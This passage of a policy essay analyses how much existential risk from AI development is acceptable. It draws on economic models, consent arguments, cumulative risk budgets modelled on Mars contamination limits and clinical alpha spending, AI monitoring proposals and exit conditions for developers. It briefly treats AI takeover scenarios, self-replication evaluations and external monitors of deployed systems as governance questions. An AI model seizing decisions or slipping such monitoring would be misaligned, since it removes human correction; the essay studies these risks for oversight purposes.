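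*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses similar economics but looks more closely at how AI might cause extinction. Its scenarios begin with an AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people. The AI may or may not take over the important decisions. If it does, its goals may conflict with human survival from the start, or they may be good at first but go wrong later, when nobody can correct them.

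Suppose each of the two failures has a 10% chance of happening after a takeover. The total risk is then 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%. A developer who tested only whether the system's goals were good at the start would miss almost half of that risk.

The later failures could take decades. The AI might keep expanding the economy while some pollutant built up, or it might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the world without it. By then, the step that caused the catastrophe would have looked like a success for years.

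Growiec and Prettner compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover with one that grows by 5% to 40% a year after it. With logarithmic utility, a planner acting for everyone would accept a 5.5% to 91% risk of immediate extinction, depending on the growth rate and how heavily the planner discounts the future. At 30% growth, a planner who discounts the future by 1% a year would accept certain extinction if it came more than about 85 years after the takeover.

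With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the same planner would accept an immediate risk of only about 1 to 13 in a million. Jones's comparable figure is 4.9%, which is thousands of times higher. The difference comes mainly from how good each model assumes life already is. Growiec and Prettner's results correspond to people consuming about 47,000 times the amount that makes life just better than death, compared with seven times in Jones's model. At 47,000 times, people already have 99.998% of the highest possible utility, so even a perfect AI could add almost nothing.

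It would therefore be a mistake to use either figure as a safety standard. Both models are much better evidence for spending money to make the next step safer. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. In most cases Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

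Such spending can also change where a developer should stop. In the first table, the fourth step fails the test at a risk of 2%, but would pass if safety work brought the risk below 0.74%.

### Can faster progress be safer?

In the models so far, society has a reason to slow down or stop once the risk outweighs the gains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing down can make an eventual catastrophe more likely. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology that carries a 1% risk of ruin each year. Getting through it in five years instead of ten lowers the total risk from 9.6% to 4.9%.

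This works only if the later stages are safer. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, although hurrying may bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to hope the risk will fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so they become willing to give up more of it for safety. In their account, the risk rises while new technologies arrive, then falls as governments spend more on controlling them.

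The benefit is modest in their own illustration, where humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65% and suddenly jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

The argument also applies mainly to state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. For risks that come from developing new technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. Doubling the pace halves the development time, so the total risk stays the same if the yearly risk doubles, but rises if haste also makes each release more dangerous. Stopping altogether is the safest course for this kind of risk.

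Since training and releasing new models are mostly step risks, the argument gives AI companies little reason to hurry. It gives them more reason if a new model would end a danger that people already face. Even then, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments respond well to the risks, and they say they are not arguing against regulation. Much of the benefit they expect from growth comes from reaching a period of strict regulation sooner.

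### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, who introduced the distinction between state and step risk, now makes a much bolder case for going ahead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he says that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically.

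Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfied:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

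The 97% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Once Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research continues, delays of up to a few years are often best. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress favours one because waiting achieves little. (If the risk is extreme and safety research achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch.)

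A more detailed version assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it. Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing its safety tests and waiting longer if it keeps failing. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

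Bostrom's case depends on treating ageing as a background risk, like the 3% in the earlier example. Ageing is such a risk for each person but not for humanity, because children are born, institutions survive their founders and people can still correct their mistakes. A failed launch would end all of that. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now and leaves future generations to later work. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply to critics included the concession that this may not be the correct view and might be only one part of a more plausible one. For anyone who gives much weight to future generations, the 97% limit is far too high.

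### The Trinity test and GPT-4

A calculation of this kind can show that a gamble is worth taking without showing that anyone is entitled to take it for everyone else. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies with the scientists who carried out Trinity, the first nuclear weapon test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question, and their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead with the test.

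In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that discussed whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The report concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds the two warnings eerily similar, because in both cases people went ahead while admitting they had not settled the question.

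The comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should in one respect. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same from one bomb to the next, so a good answer would also cover later tests of similar weapons, but we can infer little about GPT-4's successors from a finding about GPT-4, so the question must be answered again for every new model. However, OpenAI could experiment with GPT-4 before releasing it, whereas nobody could test a nuclear explosion without causing one.

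Häggström warns against applying a single limit to each release separately. Scott Aaronson set his "Faust parameter", the highest extinction risk he would accept from AI development as a whole, at 2%. If companies instead accepted a 2% risk with each model, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. Häggström doesn't name a limit of his own, but he thinks the present risk is far above it and that developers should have to show the risk is small before they deploy.

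### Eight hundred thousand expected deaths

Even some people who campaign against AI development accept a degree of risk. In a discussion on the EA Forum, Joseph Miller, who had written in support of protests to pause AI, said that a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model would be acceptable given the benefits. Another commenter called this "wild". With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means 800,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

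A third participant answered that any comparison between existential risks involves enormous numbers of lives, so a large number by itself proves little. That seems right. By Bostrom's count, about 800,000 people already die every five days. If one release ended most of those deaths a week sooner, the same arithmetic would favour it, at least if we count only deaths and not years of life lost.

The figure is still useful because a developer must then say what benefit could be worth so many lives. A slightly better chatbot clearly would not be worth them. Expected deaths also add up over a series of releases, so fifty releases with a 1 in 10,000 risk each come to about 40 million expected deaths. Miller recognised part of this problem, noting that if it took several more models to reduce other dangers, the added risk from AI might cancel out the benefit.

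Häggström makes a similar calculation for a one-in-a-million risk, which comes to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, if the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, the same risk would mean ten billion expected deaths.

### Who agreed to the gamble?

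Häggström begins his paper with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who asks the passengers first, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but this requirement is hard to extend to a technology that affects everyone. No large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. A majority decision would impose the risk on a minority that had refused it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent and says that a solid majority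 of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

A vote wouldn't make a bad gamble a good one, and future generations can't take part. But developers may gain far more from a step than everyone else does, which is a practical reason not to leave the decision to them. Suppose the fourth step in the first table would improve a company's own prospects by 30% while raising the world's from 134 to 135. At a 2% risk, continuing would be in the company's interest, although the world would be better off if it stopped. Growiec and Prettner add that the people who run AI companies are probably less averse to risk than most people, judging by their success in business.

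In Bostrom's comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but whoever launches superintelligence first decides for eight billion people. Bostrom acknowledges that their interests differ. Someone who is old or seriously ill may have little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one.

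## Cumulative risk budgets

In the earlier stopping example, a developer who capped the total risk at 5% stopped after two steps. Such a cap works only if someone tracks the risk as it accumulates. A risk budget is a fixed limit on cumulative risk, and every step uses part of it, so a release with a 0.1% risk of ruin leaves less for all later releases. Space agencies and medical researchers have used such budgets with mixed results, and several recent proposals for AI borrow parts of the idea.

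### What a budget has to settle

A cumulative risk budget needs a total, a period the total covers, a list of the activities that count toward it (do internal deployments count, or only public releases?), and an agreed way to estimate how much risk each activity adds. Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens when the budget is used up, because the total limits risk only if those activities then stop.

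Suppose governments agree that frontier AI may carry at most a 1% risk of ruin over ten years. Five developers each expect to make forty releases in that time, one every three months. Dividing this budget equally gives each developer 0.2% and each of the 200 releases 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

A limit of 0.005% per release allows the same total risk as the budget only if the number of releases stays as planned. If the developers make 400 releases, the limit allows a total risk of about 2%. The budget still allows only 1%, so they would have to halve the average risk or stop early. The budget also lets a developer make a riskier release than the limit would allow. If a model seemed valuable enough, the developer could use half its share on a single release with a 0.1% risk, and would then have about 0.0026% for each of the other 39.

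A developer whose first twenty releases went well should not get back the risk budget they used, even though the danger from those releases seems to be over. The 1% covers the risk of the whole plan, as judged at the start. Only a developer that has avoided catastrophe can ask for its budget back, so if every clean release restored the budget, no developer would ever run out and the budget would become a limit per release. A clean record can still lower the risk estimates for later releases, as far as the evidence supports it.

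Renewing the budget causes a similar problem. If governments grant a new 1% every ten years, the cumulative risk over fifty years is 4.9%. If they do so every year, it is about 39.5%, the same as for fifty releases at 1% each. Whoever sets the budget therefore also has to decide what happens when its period ends.

### A budget for contaminating Mars

In *Spacecraft Sterilization Standards and Contamination of Mars* (1965), the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman asked how clean spacecraft would have to be for scientists to finish looking for life on Mars before microbes from Earth spread there. Nobody could undo that contamination. In *Contamination of Mars* (1967), Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg pointed out that a single microbe dividing once a month could match the Earth's microbial population in less than a decade if nothing else limited its growth.

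The analysis became the basis for international limits before the paper was published. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) set limits for single missions in 1964. A lander could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of accidentally hitting the planet. In 1969 COSPAR added a limit across all missions, which kept the total chance of contaminating Mars below 1 in 1,000 for the "period of biological exploration". One definition set this period at 1968 to 1988. Each spacefaring nation received a share of that allowance.

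Checking whether the limits on single missions fit within the total of 0.1% requires adding them up across all planned missions. Sagan and Coleman had planned for 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. A 3 in 100,000 risk of accidental impact for each of the 30 flybys and orbiters adds up to 0.09%, so if every crash contaminated the planet, only 0.01% would be left for the landers. The landers' limits add up to a 0.6% chance that one of them carried an organism, which fits within the total only if such an organism had less than a 1 in 6 chance of escaping and multiplying.

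The planetary quarantine standard relied on a guess about the number of missions. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan recalled in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy* that the standard assumed as many as 60 might be needed, and noted that each completed mission could change both the later plans and the standard.

To estimate how much of the risk budget a mission would use, planners multiplied the number of microbes on board by the fraction left after sterilisation, and then by a microbe's chances of surviving the flight, reaching the surface, getting out of the spacecraft and growing on Mars. Because the total budget was fixed, they could work backwards to calculate how thoroughly they had to clean the spacecraft.

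The last factor, the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars, caused most of the trouble. Estimates of it between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, a spacecraft that needed no sterilising under the lowest estimate would need all but one in ten billion of its microbes killed under the highest.

COSPAR's study group had dealt with such gaps by having each member make a best estimate of every factor and then discussing the results. Sagan and colleagues admitted some of the probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. They concluded that the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted looser standards. Their opponents wanted to abandon the standards, some because they thought microbes had almost no chance of escaping and reproducing, others because Soviet spacecraft might have contaminated Mars already. Steg and Cornell suggested in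 *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* that the rules might be too strict if one counted the data they would prevent scientists from collecting.

COSPAR dropped its cumulative risk budget in 1984 and sorted missions into categories instead. Under the rules that followed, a lander may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, unless it is looking for life, in which case it must be sterilised to a level equivalent to 30. In a 1992 review, the National Research Council called it "difficult, if not impossible" to estimate the potential for contamination. Engineers can at least count spores, although according to the National Academies, laboratory cultures can miss as many as 99% of the microbes present.

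The budget lasted fifteen years. The spore limits are a legacy of the budget, since they came from the Viking landers, which NASA built while it was in force. But the rules no longer keep a cumulative total of risk, and each launch now starts a new period of up to fifty years.

### Alpha spending in clinical trials

Medical researchers have had more success with a budget for false positives. In a drug trial, they usually want to look at the results before the end, so that they can stop early if the drug clearly works. But every look is another chance for luck to make a useless drug seem effective. With a 5% chance of a false positive at each of five evenly spaced looks, the overall chance is about 14%. (Independent looks would give 22.6%, but each look reuses the data from the ones before.)

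Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, treat the 5% as a total to spend over the whole trial. Statisticians call this total α, and the method became known as alpha spending. Before seeing any data, the researchers choose a function α\*(t) that rises from zero at the start of the trial to 5% at the end, where t is the fraction of the trial completed. At each look they set the standard of proof so that:

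chance that a useless drug first passes at look i = α\*(tᵢ) − α\*(tᵢ₋₁)

A look that finds nothing still uses up its share, and nobody gets it back.

Lan and DeMets compare three schedules for spending a trial's 5 percentage points of false-positive risk. One spends 3.1 points by halfway, which makes the trial more likely to stop early but also more likely to miss a real effect. A steady schedule spends 2.5 points by then. The most cautious spends less than 0.6 points, so the trial is unlikely to stop very early. This suits drugs whose long-term effects matter most.

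Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't require researchers to fix the number of looks in advance, because the standard at each look depends only on that look and the ones before it. That would be useful for AI, where nobody knows how many releases there will be. If developers spent their 1% evenly over ten years, they could use 0.1% in the first year. Twenty releases that year would get 0.005% each and forty would get 0.0025%, and nobody would have to forecast the total of 200. Developers could also save most of the budget for later models if people expected those to be more dangerous.

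However, a developer has to choose the schedule before seeing what the next model can do. Otherwise, it can always find one that allows the release.

DeMets and Lan's *Interim analysis* later described looking at trial data early as established practice, with alpha spending as one way to control false positives. The method works well because statisticians can calculate how much of the false-positive budget each early look uses. They know how a trial's results would vary if the drug did nothing, but they have no comparable knowledge of how often a new AI model would cause a catastrophe.

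### Why a rate is not a budget

Koessler and colleagues cite numerical safety targets from aviation and nuclear power, two industries that people often hold up as models for AI. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

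These are rates, so they don't limit the total amount of activity. Suppose airlines fly 50 million hours a year and one type of failure occurs exactly at the permitted rate. It will happen about once every twenty years. If they fly twice as much, it will happen about once every ten, and no airline will have broken the rule. Regulators don't set a yearly risk allowance and ground planes once flights have used it up.

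A target accident rate is sensible for flying because the benefits grow with the number of flights and investigators can learn from a crash. Over a few decades, they can also check the target against the accident record. For ruin, there is no record to check, and at a constant rate the cumulative risk eventually exceeds any limit below 100%. A very low rate would still be acceptable for a limited series: 200 releases with a one-in-a-billion risk each would carry a total risk of only 0.00002%. But that total holds only if someone stops the releases at 200. A budget that renews every year indefinitely is a yearly rate, so its cumulative risk also eventually exceeds any such limit.

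Another problem is that releases, unlike flight-hours, vary in size, from minor updates to new generations of models.

### Turning a level of risk into a test for a model

For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend starting from a risk threshold, the maximum acceptable probability and severity of harm. Researchers would then model how an AI system could lead to that harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities would become capability thresholds, which companies would mainly rely on when making decisions about a model, because risk estimates are still "highly unreliable".

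This resembles the Mars case, where officials ended up limiting something they could count. But Koessler and her co-authors would keep the underlying level of risk in view, so that people could move the capability thresholds when the estimates improved. They also say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them on their own.

A budget would fit into the first step of this scheme. Governments could divide the budget among the expected releases and use each release's share as its risk threshold. Koessler and her co-authors don't propose this.

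*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much harm an AI model would add each year through cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjusts for how the company releases the model. By its central estimate, a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could stay below $1 billion of added harm a year only if safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted public access, which implies roughly $67 billion a year with such access. The inputs are the paper's own illustrative guesses, and it gives no number for biological weapons because the evidence was too thin.

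Their figure applies to one model at a time, so ten models that each added $900 million in harm a year would all pass, even if the combined harm came to $9 billion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a related gap within single models. Companies decide whether to accept each kind of risk separately, and they often have no criteria for judging the combined risk or leave them implicit. A budget can't work without such criteria, because the share of it that a model uses has to reflect every way the model might cause ruin.

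### What CENTRY keeps within budget

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitoring system with an explicit risk budget. It monitors a deployed AI system from the outside, predicts what that system will do next, and treats a large departure from its prediction as a possible sign of trouble. It then estimates whether the trouble comes from the system's datasets, hardware or models, and changes the configuration to reduce the risk. Each of these three components has a maximum allowable risk, and the total budget is the sum of those limits.

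Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with a made-up medical assistant. A clinician asks about taking two medicines together, and the assistant replies confidently, without citing a source, that no special monitoring is needed. CENTRY had estimated a 4% chance of such a reply, so it flags the exchange. It rates the dataset's risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, while the ratings for the hardware and the model are well below their limits. CENTRY therefore switches off a doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. These changes lower the dataset's predicted rating to about 0.02.

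The budget here is a ceiling on current risk, like a speed limit. A system that runs just below the ceiling for ten years uses up none of the budget, and once a risk falls, the full budget is available again.

One result in the paper comes closer to alpha spending. It sets a total probability that any component will exceed its ceiling during a coming period, and divides that probability among the components and time steps. With a total of 1%, three components and 100 steps, each component gets about 0.0033% per step. But this limits the chance of exceeding a ceiling, and the calculation covers only future steps, so past risks don't use up any of the total. Another result adds up excess risk over time, but only within a single episode, from when CENTRY detects a problem until it has contained it.

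CENTRY doesn't sum the risk over successive releases or across developers. If a company replaced the medical assistant with a more capable one every few months, the risk from earlier versions wouldn't count toward the new one's budget. The guarantees also assume that the estimated probabilities are well calibrated. Engineers can test calibration for bad medical advice, which happens often enough to count, but not for ruin.

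### Counting across companies

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something closer to monitoring the whole series of gambles. It draws on the history of banking regulation, which before 2008 focused on individual banks and missed the risk building up across all of them. Mehta wants to detect the same kind of build-up "across models, labs, and time", starting with the models that companies use internally.

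Each model would get a score equal to its training compute multiplied by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector. A public coordinator would add up the scores of the most important companies' models, demand stronger safeguards when the sum rose quickly, and relax them in calmer periods.

This responds to how fast risk builds up, not how much has accumulated, so a slow climb could continue indefinitely. Because the scale is relative, the autonomy scores would also stay the same if every company's models became twice as autonomous together. None of these proposals sets a fixed limit on the combined risk of successive releases from all developers.

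### Estimates that are wrong by a factor of 100

The experience with Mars suggests the objection that nobody can estimate the risk of each release. If every estimate were 100 times too low, 200 releases that each seemed to carry a 0.005% risk would each carry 0.5%, and the total risk would be about 63% instead of 1%.

A limit per release has the same weakness, but a budget can at least charge for doubt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the estimate of 0.005% is right and a 10% chance that the true risk is 100 times higher. The release should then cost:

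0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.0545%

At that level of risk per release, the 1% budget allows about 18 releases instead of 200. If better testing reduced the chance of such an error from 10% to 1%, the budget would allow about 100. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to produce better evidence. Mehta similarly requires stronger safeguards for less tested models. An hour of testing with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with access only to its outputs, although Mehta stresses that these weights are placeholders.

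But the 10% is a guess too, and whoever makes it can choose a convenient figure. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. At a minimum, the estimates should come from someone who doesn't profit from the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision.

A cruder budget based on the number of releases might therefore last longer, because anyone can count releases, even though nobody knows exactly how risky each one is. Governments could allow a fixed number above a given capability threshold, and reconsider only when there was much better evidence about the risk of each.

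### Splitting releases and spending up to the limit

Developers could try to evade a budget by splitting a release into parts or calling it something else. If the budget counts risk, splitting gains nothing in principle, because ten updates with a 0.0005% risk each use as much of it as one release with a 0.005% risk. Splitting helps if small steps are exempt, or if the budget only counts releases. Relabelling is harder to prevent. In the earlier hypothetical case, the company made its model much more dangerous by raising its customers' hourly prompt limit, without releasing anything.

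The remedy is to count any change that adds exposure against the risk budget. COSPAR partly did this by setting limits for flybys and orbiters, which were never supposed to touch Mars. Mehta would have the coordinator rescore a model whenever its reach changed, and would give even an isolated frontier model a minimum score for reach, since a company can connect it to other systems very quickly. Such rules need someone inside the company who can see the changes, and there will always be borderline cases.

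A budget might also encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, because an allowance looks like permission. The effect would be worst near the end of the budget period if any unused allowance expired. Safety engineers have a rule that would partly address this, which is that even a tolerable risk must be kept as low as reasonably practicable. A release would then have to be worth its risk as well as fit within the budget.

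Some industries also accept a new risk if equal or greater reductions elsewhere offset it. An AI developer could claim credit in this way for a model that helped prevent pandemics. Allowing this seems unwise, at least at first, because a company can easily overstate a future benefit, while the new risk uses up part of the budget immediately.

### Who could hand out the shares?

In American aviation, the regulator, rather than airlines or manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. No one has that authority over frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the level of risk, but Anterola and colleagues find that no existing body could enforce even a common minimum standard. California's law, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a shared threshold. Mehta proposes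 a voluntary pilot because neither American agency in the plan can currently require companies to report AI incidents.

An allocation doesn't necessarily need a world government. COSPAR is a committee of scientists, and its limits took effect because national agencies such as NASA wrote them into their own rules. Similarly, an international committee sets banking standards and national supervisors apply them. Both cases were easier than AI, though. Only a few governments could send anything to Mars, and no company stood to earn billions by getting there first. An AI budget would also have to make room for a sixth developer, either by shrinking the other five shares or by reserving some of the total, and competition for shares could be fierce.

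A company can adopt a risk budget for its releases on its own. It could announce that it will accept no more than a 0.2% risk of ruin over ten years, have outsiders estimate how much of that budget each step uses, and publish how much remains. The promise would not bind its competitors, and the estimates would be poor. But everyone could see when the budget had run out by the company's own figures, and whether the company then stopped.

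## What makes an exit condition effective

A company that has used up its published risk budget can still release another model unless it has bound itself not to. It can dispute the estimates, or decide that an urgent release shouldn't count against the budget. An exit condition has to remain binding despite these arguments, which will come up when the people making them most want to continue.

### The parts of an exit condition

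A complete exit condition needs a trigger that outsiders can observe, a way to measure it, and a threshold. It must specify what the developer has to do once the threshold is reached, by what deadline, and who decides. The decision-maker should have nothing to gain from continuing. The exit condition also needs a resumption condition, so that everyone knows what would end the stop.

The promise "we would stop if it became unsafe" specifies only an action, and even that is vague, because stopping could mean withholding one model or ending all training. Two honest executives could disagree about whether it was time to stop, and the company could continue without either of them breaking the promise.

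In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the LessWrong writer annawang proposes a much more precise rule. A developer could use a new checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) internally only for safety testing until X days after filing its hash with an outside auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer cannot test one version and then use another. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90.

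| Part | "We would stop if it became unsafe" | annawang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "It" becomes unsafe | The developer has a more capable checkpoint |
| Measurement | None | Capability tests and a filed hash |
| Level | None | Substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait |
| Required action | "Stop" | No internal use except safety testing |
| Decision-maker | The company | Lawmakers set X, and an auditor holds the hash |
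| Deadline | None | Applies from the start, for X days |
| Resumption condition | None | X days have passed |

"Substantially" still leaves room for argument, and the developer makes the first judgement, facing a penalty if that judgement proves wrong. The last row matters more, because it lets the developer use the checkpoint after X days whatever the tests found. This rule is easy to check, but it only imposes a delay. To make it an exit condition, lawmakers would have to replace the fixed number of days with a test result that a model might never achieve.

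A deadline for acting is easy to overlook, but without one, a company can spend months investigating whether a trigger has fired while its staff keep using the model.

### Why the condition has to come first

A company usually decides whether to release a model after paying to train it. Suppose training costs $10 billion, the model will earn $12 billion, and the company puts the expected harm to itself from releasing it at $3 billion. If it knew all this beforehand, it would not train the model, because it would lose $1 billion. Once it has spent the $10 billion, however, releasing the model leaves it $9 billion better off than withholding it. Neither decision is a mistake when the company makes it, but the company would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

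The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and says it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway. Similarly, if an AI company's customers and investors expect it to release whatever it trains, they will make plans that depend on the next model, and those plans will make that model harder to withhold.

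People also find it hard to abandon their own failing projects, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played executives dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund in the first round, while others inherited a predecessor's choice. Staw then told them how the funded part had performed and gave them another $20 million to allocate. The students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that part about $13 million, more than any other group did.

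The experiment's subjects were students spending imaginary money, and frontier AI companies have mostly had commercial successes. The experiment is most relevant to a company whose model has just caused a serious incident, since the executives who approved the model may also decide whether to continue.

Success and competition also create pressure to continue. A clean record makes the next step look safer than the evidence warrants. When a rival has just released a better model, a company loses more by waiting than it would have a month earlier, although the danger of its own model hasn't changed. An exit condition is easier to agree on in advance, when nobody knows whose project it will stop.

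However, writing down an exit condition doesn't make people believe it will be followed. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that it is hard to trust a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous, and that slowing down now would show the company was serious and give governments more time to reach an agreement. This is a good objection to a promise that can be broken without penalty. Kydland and Prescott's example suggests outlawing construction on the flood plain instead of repeating the government's warning. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a large fine, or an auditor with the power to keep a model switched off.

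### Rules written in ignorance

The people who write an exit condition know less than the people who will have to apply it. A rule that stops any training run above a certain amount of computing power will trigger too late if better methods produce the same abilities with a tenth as much, and too early if large runs turn out to be safe. A company could then have to choose between obeying a rule that no longer makes sense and getting into the habit of breaking its rules.

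False alarms matter less when the possible loss is very large. Suppose ruin leaves nothing of value, each stop loses 1% of the value of the world's prospects, and a justified stop avoids a 10% risk of ruin. The rule is then worth having if more than about one alarm in ten is real. If a justified stop avoids only a 0.1% risk, no stop is worthwhile, even when the alarm is real. Whether an imprecise rule is acceptable therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks the steps are.

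In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make models more capable. The company loses little by having to fix these shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety research also makes models more capable. That is mildly encouraging for rules made in advance. But the result covers only rules that keep the shares constant, and a company could lose much more by stopping at the wrong time than by setting a share slightly wrong.

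A rule can also come with a procedure for revising it. The procedure might require a company to get an outside body's approval for any change, publish the old version beside the new one, and apply a looser rule only to models whose training starts at least six months later. The delay would prevent the company from loosening the rule for a model it was already holding back. Tighter rules could apply immediately. The shuttle programme changed its definition of a failed turbine blade while the blades kept cracking. Under such a procedure, it would at least have had to defend the change publicly.

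An exit condition also needs a procedure for emergencies. Under annawang's rule, the auditor could authorise the early use of one named checkpoint to respond to a specific incident, for instance if a patched model could counter another model that was already causing damage. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the exception.

The alternative to an imperfect rule may be a worse one written in a hurry. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI development soon, perhaps after more harmful incidents. He warns that policymakers will resort to a flawed approach if nobody has worked out how to do it.

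### When the baseline moves

An exit condition also has to specify the baseline for comparing risk. Many companies use marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk at some baseline. The baseline is usually the models and tools already available, so a model passes if it adds little to what people can already do.

Judging a single release by its marginal risk makes sense. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Blocking it would deprive people of a useful model without making them much safer. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but they want the increase measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart disease is far worse than a 5%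 rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart disease kills far more people.

A limit on the risk each model may add doesn't cap the total risk if each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year without AI, and a model passes if it raises the current risk by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Twenty models can pass and together raise the yearly risk to 3%. If the test instead allows a relative increase of 10% each time, the risk can reach 6.7% after twenty models and 17.4% after thirty. If the baseline stayed fixed at 1% and the limit were 0.1 points, a second model that added another 0.1 points would fail.

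*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument about exponential growth in risk and especially criticizes comparing a new open-weight model with the developer's previous one. A model's danger may be temporary while the company can still withdraw it, but treating that model as part of the baseline for an open release makes that danger permanent.

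Competitors can also give each other excuses. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% if neither of two companies' models is available, 2.9% if one is and 3% if both are. Each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds only 0.1 points to the risk, because the other's is already there, even though the two models together add 2 points. Koessler and colleagues worry about an even worse version, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its rivals to.

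Companies have already written such comparisons into their policies. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when justifying a deployment. The assessors lowered the company's score for how well it defines its risk tolerance.

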